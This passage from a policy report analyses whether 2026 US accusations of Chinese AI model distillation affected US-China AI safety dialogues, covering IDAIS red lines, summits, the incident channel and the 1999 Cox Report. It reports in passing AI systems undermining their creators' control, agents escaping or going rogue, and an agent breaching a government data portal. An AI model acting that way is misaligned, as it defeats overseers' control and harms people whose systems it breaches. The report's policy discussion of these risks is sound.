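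There are also too few meetings for a count to show much. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, puts the number of Track 1.5 and Track II discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023 at a dozen. That is about four a year, so one or two cancellations could easily look like an ordinary gap between meetings. The intervals between IDAIS meetings were about four, six, ten and nine months. The longest ran from September 2024 to July 2025, before the companies' complaints of February 2026. After the Shanghai meeting, the organisers said they planned the next one for early 2026, and they held it in April.

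### The red lines of 2024

The IDAIS scientists called for red lines at their first meeting, in October 2023. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they wanted some lines to be so serious that crossing one would require people to shut down the system and every copy of it at once. CHAI is an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Five months later, in Beijing, they wrote down what the lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

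- Unless people explicitly approve and help, an AI system should be unable to make copies of itself or upgrade itself.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
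- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross any of the other lines.

The signers also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. International auditors would check whether each country's rules met the common standard, and companies from countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

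The 24 signatories included the Canada-based computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The next day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the company heads included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, and that the officials were enthusiastic.

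Chinese and American experts had agreed on the lines, but no government had promised to enforce them, and companies kept building frontier models. By April 2026, these models were close to the line on cyberattacks, which forbids systems able to do serious damage on their own, whether or not anyone has used them that way. The scientists who met in London that month wrote that some of the models could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks.

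### The statements compared

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the scientists at the September 2024 Venice meeting asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their wider competition over AI capabilities. They also called for research into verification, meaning ways for a state to check what developers, and possibly other states, claim about safety. They specified that these methods should be secure and preserve privacy, which is the nearest they came to addressing the fear of leaks. A government could use such a method to confirm that a test took place without seeing the model itself.

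The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 concentrated on AI systems that deceive people. In earlier statements the scientists had treated most risks as future ones, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that they now wrote that some existing systems showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia's chief executive signed the statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the proposals, which include an international body to coordinate standards and verification for the red lines.

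The National Committee's October 2025 agreement came from a more political group. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans. Xu Lin of the Green Fund led the Chinese side, which included Xiao Qian and Gong Ke. The group recommended that both governments promote red lines at the United Nations and start talks on compatible ways of testing models. It also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control that was not "subject to bilateral pressures". The delegates evidently expected politics to interfere with discussion of loss of control and tried to protect it before the distillation dispute reached Washington's agenda.

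In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. They want suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, and they want technical guardrails on AI used in biology. They agree that nobody should ever create "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things.

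The London statement followed in April. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) published it in Chinese and English on 27 May in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signers warn that, on current trends, people with very few resources will within a year be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

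| Text | Who signed | Main requests | Theft, distillation or model security |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | 24 scientists, governance experts and company leaders | Five red lines, registration of models, international audit | No mention, though the signers want to prevent "proliferation" of the most dangerous technologies |
| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | 31 people, including staff of Zhipu and Anthropic | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, verification | No mention |
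| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | About 30 people, including staff of StepFun and Anthropic | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe | None in the organisers' summary |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, October 2025 | Delegations of former officials, scholars and business people | Red lines at the UN, talks on testing, no cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres | A general clause on respecting intellectual property |
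| NTI and the Chinese arms control association, February 2026 | One officer of each organisation | Seven measures on biosecurity | No mention |
| IDAIS, London, April 2026, as published by Tsinghua AIR | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and others | Testing before release, access controls, protection of infrastructure, DNA screening | No mention |

The October agreement's clause on data centres may matter more for theft than its clause on intellectual property. Breaking into a data centre to copy a model's weights is an attack in the ordinary sense of the word, but governments often distinguish espionage, which they all practise, from attacks that damage or disable a system. The delegates didn't say whether they meant to include espionage. If a future agreement covered copying weights, Washington would get a Chinese promise about the kind of theft that American companies fear most, though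 the promise wouldn't cover distillation.

### Whether anything narrowed after February 2026

American industry made its complaint public in February. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page dates the group's brief on adversarial distillation to the 23rd, the same day as Anthropic's announcement. If the accusations had made experts more cautious, the statements signed after that date might be narrower.

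The later statements don't mention theft, but that isn't evidence that the accusations affected them, because most of the earlier ones didn't mention it either. In 2024, the Beijing signers wrote about proliferation but left out guarding model weights, which would have fitted easily there. The omission is odder in the London statement, which warns that criminals and terrorists could get hold of dangerous capabilities. Stealing a model is an obvious way to do that, yet the statement doesn't ask developers to protect the weights. The signers may have considered theft a matter for each company and its government, or Chinese and American signers may have avoided a subject they expected to argue about.

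The experts did change whose behaviour they discuss. The Beijing red lines apply to AI systems whoever uses them, and the October 2025 agreement would restrain the two governments. The 2026 biosecurity and London statements deal mainly with "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. So does a Brookings report that MacCarthy and Schonander count among the year's results from unofficial talks. Two countries that accuse each other of bad faith can agree fairly easily about terrorists, because neither has to admit that it is a danger itself.

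The theft accusations probably didn't cause this shift. The biosecurity statement came out in the same month as the first company complaints and, by its own account, built on earlier Track II discussions. By April the experts also had a more direct reason to worry about criminals. The London signers describe AI systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Both governments had just been alarmed by this ability when Anthropic announced Mythos.

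The English and Chinese versions of the London statement define non-state actors differently. The English version covers "individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权的行为者). A private company that hacks under contract to a state would seem to fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. The difference may just be loose translation, but negotiators would need to resolve it because Washington has long complained about such hackers.

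The London statement is also narrower on how countries would check on each other. The Beijing signers wanted an international audit, the Venice signers wanted states to be able to verify each other's claims, and the Shanghai signers wanted a coordinating body. The London signers asked each leading country to build its own capacity to test models and to share signs of AI-enabled attacks, but they didn't call for inspections or a new institution. The short deadline and the focus on criminals seem sufficient to explain the change, though it is also what one would expect if people had become afraid of letting the other side look at their models. The signers were writing about a danger they expected within twelve months, and nobody can build an international inspectorate in that time. A promise to fight criminals also needs less verification than a promise to restrain oneself.

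The London signers asked for more in other respects. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, backed by a "legal compact" because they thought voluntary promises weren't enough. They added that delay matters most for frontier open-weight models, since nobody can recall one after publication. This would fall heavily on Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open-weight models. Yao and Zhang signed the statement with this clause in it. Chinese scientists could have been expected to refuse the clause if the February accusations had persuaded them that safety limits were a trap.

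The timing of these texts limits how much they prove. The London meeting ended on 19 April, four days before Kratsios's memorandum, so the signers had seen the companies' complaints and a bill in Congress but not an official White House accusation. Tsinghua's institutes publicised the statement in late May and early June, after the memorandum and the State Department's cable, and apparently saw no need to distance themselves from it. But none of these texts comes from after July, when the accusation against Moonshot brought a threat of sanctions. The only evidence for that period is the testimony of people like Sacks and Shanahan.

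### Who stopped signing

American pressure may have affected who signed the IDAIS statements. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines in Beijing, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. Three leading figures of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed in Beijing and two in Venice. In early 2025 the United States put both organisations on the Entity List, and nobody from either signed in Shanghai that July.

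A listing doesn't forbid a scientist from signing a statement, but the organisers may have become more careful about whom they invited, or the scientists may have lost interest in meeting Americans after the US punished their institutions. Either explanation would support the view that sanctions harm dialogue more than accusations do, and would be a reason for caution about proposals to list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

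The evidence is thin, however. Other people who signed both 2024 statements, including Yang Yaodong of Peking University, also did not sign the Shanghai statement. Two Shanghai institutions helped host the meeting, which may have brought in more local researchers and left fewer places for people from Beijing. Some people may also have attended without signing.

The effect of accusations alone is harder to test. In Shanghai in July 2025, StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the same statement as Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. In September 2026, the American agencies named StepFun among the companies that had distilled American models. It would be informative to see whether people in their positions sign together again. The four scientists who founded the series (Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin) all signed in London, but this is weaker evidence of continuity because they are the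 people least likely to give up on the series. Slightly better evidence is that Xudong Pan, a less senior researcher at Fudan, signed in Shanghai and contributed to the Singapore document in May 2026.

### The people who aren't in the room

Journalists interview people who still attend, so reports on how busy the dialogues are are unlikely to include someone who quit in spring because a colleague called them naive or an employer's lawyers objected. The signed texts also don't record who declined an invitation, who attended but refused to sign, or which paragraphs the drafters deleted to keep everyone's agreement.

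Full attendance and favourable accounts from participants could hide a loss of technical expertise. Suppose that 20 Chinese engineers attended a dialogue in 2025, and that eight stayed away in 2026 because American officials had accused their companies of theft. If the organisers replaced them with eight professors of international relations, a reporter would still find a full room and plenty of people willing to call the discussion substantive. The participants might not notice much change, even though nobody in the room could any longer answer certain questions about how the Chinese models work.

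Confidentiality makes such losses harder to detect. During the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and other partners held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. It followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. An American who knew that a Chinese engineer had dropped out couldn't tell a journalist without breaking the rule.

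Because these meetings are private, the public texts probably understate what the experts discuss. Sacks values the meetings partly because people can speak candidly without having to reach a public consensus. Chinese and American participants may have argued at length about distillation in private and agreed to leave it out of anything they signed. Sun also sees Track II as a place for unresolved questions, and suggests using it to work out which strategic weapons besides nuclear ones should stay under human control. The two governments have no agreed definition of that category.

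The organisers could settle some of this without naming anyone. They could publish how many people they invited in 2025 and 2026, how many refused, what kinds of institution those who refused worked for, and how many refused because of visa problems.

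## What happened in the government talks

Government talks are better documented publicly than unofficial ones, because both sides announce when their leaders meet and usually publish what they agreed. In 2026, each of the main American accusations came within about two months of a meeting where the two governments discussed AI. All of these meetings went ahead, though they have produced very little in writing.

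| What Washington said or did | Next government talks | Time between | What the talks produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: chip export controls | May 2024: Geneva | 19 months | Complaints from both sides |
| Chip controls still in force | November 2024: Biden–Xi meeting in Peru | – | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| 23 April 2026: White House memorandum on distillation | 13–15 May: Beijing summit | 20 days | Agreement to hold a dialogue on AI |
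| 22 July: accusation against Moonshot and threat of sanctions | 20 September: trade talks in New York | 60 days | First exchange on AI |
| 8 September: advisory naming six companies | 20 September: the same trade talks; 23–25 September: Washington summit | 12 and 15 days | Agreement on a standing dialogue and an incident channel |
| By 30 October: spy allegation; 16 November: rule on remote access to chips | 19 November: Shenzhen meeting | About 20 days; 3 days | Unwritten understanding on military AI |

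### Geneva and Peru

The Geneva talks grew out of a summit near San Francisco six months earlier, where Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Four people who attended in Geneva told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, by Keaten and Chan of the Associated Press, reports both governments' accounts of the talks. The Americans said they had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, which is a different accusation from theft, and the Chinese said they had protested against "restrictions and pressure".

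Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington hadn't lifted its chip controls, so Beijing could evidently accept a safety commitment while its main grievance remained. The commitment was narrow, and both countries could still use AI to detect an attack, for example, or to advise the people who decide how to respond.

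Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". If he is right, American indifference explains at least part of the long gap before May 2026. The gap began about a year before OpenAI and Anthropic made their complaints, so the accusations can't have caused it.

### From the April memorandum to the Beijing summit

In the week of President Trump's visit to Beijing, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He attributed this to the belief that AI is a race with a single winner, and he didn't mention theft in the remarks quoted. A senior official said on the Sunday before the summit that the White House wanted a channel for discussing AI but hadn't decided how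 formal it should be.

The two presidents then agreed to hold a dialogue. Kratsios had made this easier by not accusing the Chinese government, so Trump could complain about Chinese companies and still negotiate with Xi.

The agreement left nearly everything open. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Fudan University's AI governance centre was more hopeful and thought the summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The first session did not take place for another four months.

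### The threat of sanctions in July

Reuters reported the planned dialogue on 21 July. American officials accused Moonshot the next day, after the governments had settled on September, so the dispute over Moonshot didn't cause that delay. The governments kept to their plan.

Washington apparently meant to raise the copying of American technology at the summit. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that the risks of frontier AI and the protection of intellectual property were both expected to top the agenda. The accusations could therefore be a subject for negotiation as well as an obstacle to it. Asia Times also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected it to tighten controls anyway. They therefore had little goodwill to lose over the accusation against Moonshot.

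Triolo warned of retaliation that week, but his warning remains untested because Washington doesn't appear to have punished any company over distillation before the summit. The talks continued despite the threat of sanctions in July, but that doesn't show whether they would continue if Washington imposed them.

The administration was also divided. David Sacks, whom Reuters calls a White House AI adviser, wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that leading American laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Bessent, who had threatened the sanctions on Chinese companies, also led the American side in the trade talks with China, which gave him a reason to delay them.

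### The first exchange

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, 12 days after the three security agencies' advisory. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) says only that the AI part of the meeting took place. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesperson called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same ministry had threatened countermeasures about two weeks earlier.

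Neither government has published the topics of the talks, so it is unknown whether anyone mentioned distillation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

Because the AI dialogue was part of the trade talks, the participants were senior enough to make commitments, and they could discuss a threat of sanctions directly with the officials who might carry it out or retaliate. But a treasury secretary and a vice-premier can't compare methods for testing a model. If the dialogue stays with the trade negotiators, a dispute over tariffs could also stop it, even if neither side has any complaint about AI.

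The Washington summit followed from 23 to 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

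### What each government wrote down

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. Xinhua published the Chinese list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording below is as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

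| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

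The two versions match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording. The main difference is the term for AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using its own. The difference is probably harmless while Washington uses the new term for all AI. But many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and by that definition a present-day AI agent that went rogue wouldn't count as an "SI incident". The two governments could settle this by defining an incident, which they haven't done publicly.

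Each government covered the dialogue and the channel in three sentences, without saying which agencies would take part or when the channel would open. Neither mentioned theft, distillation or intellectual property, although Washington had reportedly wanted intellectual property near the top of the agenda. American officials may have raised it privately or dropped it to get an agreement. In either case, the two governments agreed to a safety dialogue without Beijing conceding anything on distillation or Washington withdrawing its accusations.

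The White House's wording is one small sign that relations between the leaders weren't cooling. In May, it wanted a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity" (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). In September, about two weeks after the advisory, it wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same words as in the Chinese list.

Two days after the Chinese list appeared, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports his reply that the United Nations should be the main channel, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Beijing evidently doesn't want to set the world's AI rules with Washington alone, or at least doesn't want to be seen doing so.

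### The Shenzhen meeting

Relations were under more strain before the next meeting. The spy allegation was public by the end of October, but Bessent did not mention it when he addressed the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was an unusually specific public account of what the dialogue should do.

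Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* thought the scandal would add tension but not dominate the agenda or prevent useful talks. After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents hadn't discussed the scandal, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

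On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules against remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) describes the rule as part of an effort to close loopholes after the Nvidia scandal, and reports that it took effect on the day the presidents met. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the two still talked for about an hour, and that Trump told Xi that as long as they were both in charge "we are never going to have a problem".

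This was the hardest test the talks faced in 2026. Beijing faced an actual restriction as well as an accusation, yet it did not cancel the meeting or, as far as the published accounts show, retaliate before it. This is some evidence that a new measure would not necessarily end the talks. But the rule closed a gap in controls that China had lived with for four years. Putting DeepSeek or Alibaba on the Entity List for theft would single out companies that China is proud of, and Beijing might show less restraint.

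### An understanding nobody wrote down

In the most important reported result from Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November. The presidents didn't include this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

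Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may have no real chance to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain in human hands.

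The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. He had said much the same in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September, so his words don't confirm a new military commitment. If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to something broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But both governments publicly endorsed the 2024 statement, while either leader could easily deny the Shenzhen understanding later.

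Trump added to the confusion by announcing on the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. In the same press conference, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of economics, thought that the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He evidently did not conclude that joint risk management was a trick.

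### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. In its report on plans for an AI hotline, VOA expected the next round during or around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The accounts of the summit describe the presidents' conversation but no separate session of officials on AI. The two governments could count a few minutes of that conversation as the promised exchange, or they could have held a meeting that nobody has reported.

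The incident channel has no known opening date, staff or procedure. In mid-November, AFP still described it as an idea that the two presidents would try to advance. Triolo told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thought they would probably need technical staff to run it.

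The governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in the Straits Times report whether a stolen model would also count.

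Depending on the answer to his question, the safety channel could become another place for accusations. If US officials used it to complain about distillation, Chinese officials might stop answering quickly, and the delay could be dangerous when an AI agent was out of control. There is a safety case for including the theft of a model's weights, but ordinary complaints about fake accounts can wait for a diplomatic meeting.

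The fear of leaks will probably arise here too. To persuade Beijing that an attack was an accident, an American official might have to describe how the agent got out and what it could do. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. No one has reported that this fear has delayed the work.

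Since Shenzhen, the governments have been busy with other subjects. On 25 November, Beijing protested against reported plans for new American tariffs (Africanews, *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs*, 2026). On 1 December, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the United States wasn't "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Chinese officials who suspect containment could welcome the assurance, though Colby also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi expected to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time that year.

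### Other reasons the talks continued

Fear of the technology is the best-documented reason for the talks. Mythos had alarmed both governments before the May summit. The July break-in at Hugging Face turned out to involve nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. The incident channel is a direct response to that problem, which exists whether or not Chinese companies distill American models.

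This explanation fits Trump less well. He kept dismissing the dangers, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By 20 November, after a series of technology outages in the United States, he was saying that super intelligence "may be too super". His officials seem to have taken the danger seriously before he did.

Both governments also had much to lose from a breakdown in trade talks. In September they extended their truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by two months. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to prolong the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. A walkout over distillation would have put those aims at risk. The Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen was more cynical, saying that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".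 In his view, Beijing would keep attending the talks however insulted it felt, and its attendance would be little evidence of whether it wanted safety rules.

Talks between the two militaries also increased in the same months as the AI talks, though none of them dealt with AI theft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) lists meetings on maritime safety in May and November and one on crisis communication in early November. A general improvement in relations therefore explains much of what happened, and the AI dialogue may have benefited from it despite the accusations.

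The leaders' personal interest is harder to measure, but there are many signs of it. Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he hadn't done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump talked of his "very special relationship" with Xi and had good reason to want a diplomatic success after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Chan thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead also gave him more freedom to approve talks on AI. That resembles the argument that a secure country is freer to negotiate, except that Trump's confidence came from being ahead, while his own agencies were warning that Chinese companies were copying American models.

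These explanations could all be true, but each depends on conditions that may not last. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, alarm may fade if there are no more incidents, and a dialogue that depends on two presidents getting on may not continue after either leaves office. Accusations that did little visible harm in 2026 might do more once these conditions change.

### What a completed meeting can hide

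Every 2026 meeting in the table was already planned, or part of a planned series, when the US made its accusation. At the state dinner on 14 May, Trump had invited Xi to Washington for 24 September, and the date for China to host in Shenzhen was also set. Cancelling a summit at that stage takes a serious breach. An accusation is more likely to affect the agenda, who comes to prepare the summit and how much officials are willing to write down.

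There have also been too few meetings to detect even a fairly large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a summit has a 95% chance of going ahead if no accusation precedes it and an 80% chance if one does, and that the outcomes are independent. Three summits would all go ahead about 86% of the time without accusations (0.95³) and about 51% of the time with them (0.8³). So three summits could easily all go ahead even if accusations quadrupled the risk of cancellation from 5% to 20%.

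The planned talks may also have limited how the US acted on its accusations. If officials held back sanctions in September to protect the summit, then successful meetings followed the accusations because Washington chose a form of pressure that would not derail them.

Any harm from the accusations is more likely to show in what the talks achieved. Bessent expected an exchange on testing models, but nine days later the published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting didn't mention one. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to discuss testing with a government that had just accused their country of spying and restricted its access to chips. American officials may have feared giving away too much. Or the presidents may have left the subject to a later meeting because they also had to cover Taiwan, trade and Iran in an hour.

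The slow progress of the AI incident channel is equally ambiguous. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but they still hadn't finished it by early December. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration. The memorandum has nothing to do with stolen models, so the AI channel could also be delayed for reasons other than the accusations.

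## Earlier cases and measured effects

The AI talks of 2026 are too recent to show whether accusations of theft do lasting damage, but the outcomes of two older disputes are known. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs, and an exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and 16 months later the two presidents made a deal about hacking. Researchers have also measured what happened to scientists after American agencies began investigating their links with China in 2018.

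### What the nuclear laboratories did together

Scientists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, began meeting Chinese weapons scientists in the late 1970s. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wanted to turn these contacts into a regular programme. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes his 1994 visit to a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing, where he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". The Soviet Union had recently collapsed, and he feared that China might also lose control of nuclear material. In July 1994 the State Department asked for scientific exchanges on arms control and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The Chinese academy that designs the country's warheads agreed to take part in 1995.

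Nancy Prindle managed China projects at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories involved. She described the work while it was still going on in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). The main project was a July 1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to guard nuclear material, using a vault-like room containing real material. The Chinese brought instruments that measure the material without damaging it, and the Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. A year earlier, 18 Chinese weapons scientists had traveled 28 hours to attend a workshop held by American scientists on controlling nuclear exports. The US embassy called the workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

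Both governments worried about leaks from the start. In 1996 the Americans proposed recording the tremors from mine blasts in both countries, so that monitors wouldn't mistake a blast for a nuclear test. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests refused because it feared the data would reveal how powerful past tests had been. A group from several US agencies had to approve every topic. Marco Di Capua, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory, describes the other precautions in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford University. Counterintelligence officers briefed the Livermore scientists before each trip and questioned them afterwards. Delegations brought their own interpreters, and even members who knew Chinese spoke English.

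Hecker thinks the caution did harm. He had hoped to begin with basic science, which he considers the best way to build trust, but officials limited the work to safeguards and arms control. Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapon designers as a result. He says most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage at the time, so suspicion had narrowed the exchange several years before anyone made a public accusation.

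Even so, the programme was growing by late 1998. Its joint steering committee planned to try one of the demonstrated techniques at a Chinese fuel plant and to discuss practice inspections under the nuclear test ban treaty. It also planned work on seismic detection of nuclear tests with the institute that had refused in 1996. People who had feared leaks were becoming more willing to cooperate as they got to know each other. This makes it harder to argue that the exchange was already failing when the accusation came.

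### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a document with details of the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. Investigators suspected that the information had come from the weapons laboratories. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox first investigated satellite launches, then took up the warhead case in October 1998. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*, all nine committee members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved the classified report issued on 3 January 1999. The White House released some of the report's conclusions that month, and the committee published a version of nearly 900 pages on 25 May.

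The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. It said much less about the laboratory exchange. In the passages quoted in Di Capua (1999), *The Cox Report and the US–China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, the committee wrote that visits let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official meetings and "facilitate the targeting" of weapons scientists. The passages don't identify a secret that China obtained through the exchange. Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that the programme had helped China's weapons work.

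The espionage charge had some basis. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence. It concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its later work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. It also pointed out that contacts between the laboratories could help improve safety and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and asked for a separate assessment of those contacts. Hecker says Congress and the government ignored this advice.

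Nobody has produced evidence that Chinese companies used safety dialogues to distill American models. In 1999 the exchange suffered despite a similar lack of evidence, because it brought the accused institutions into American laboratories.

### The accusation or the bombing

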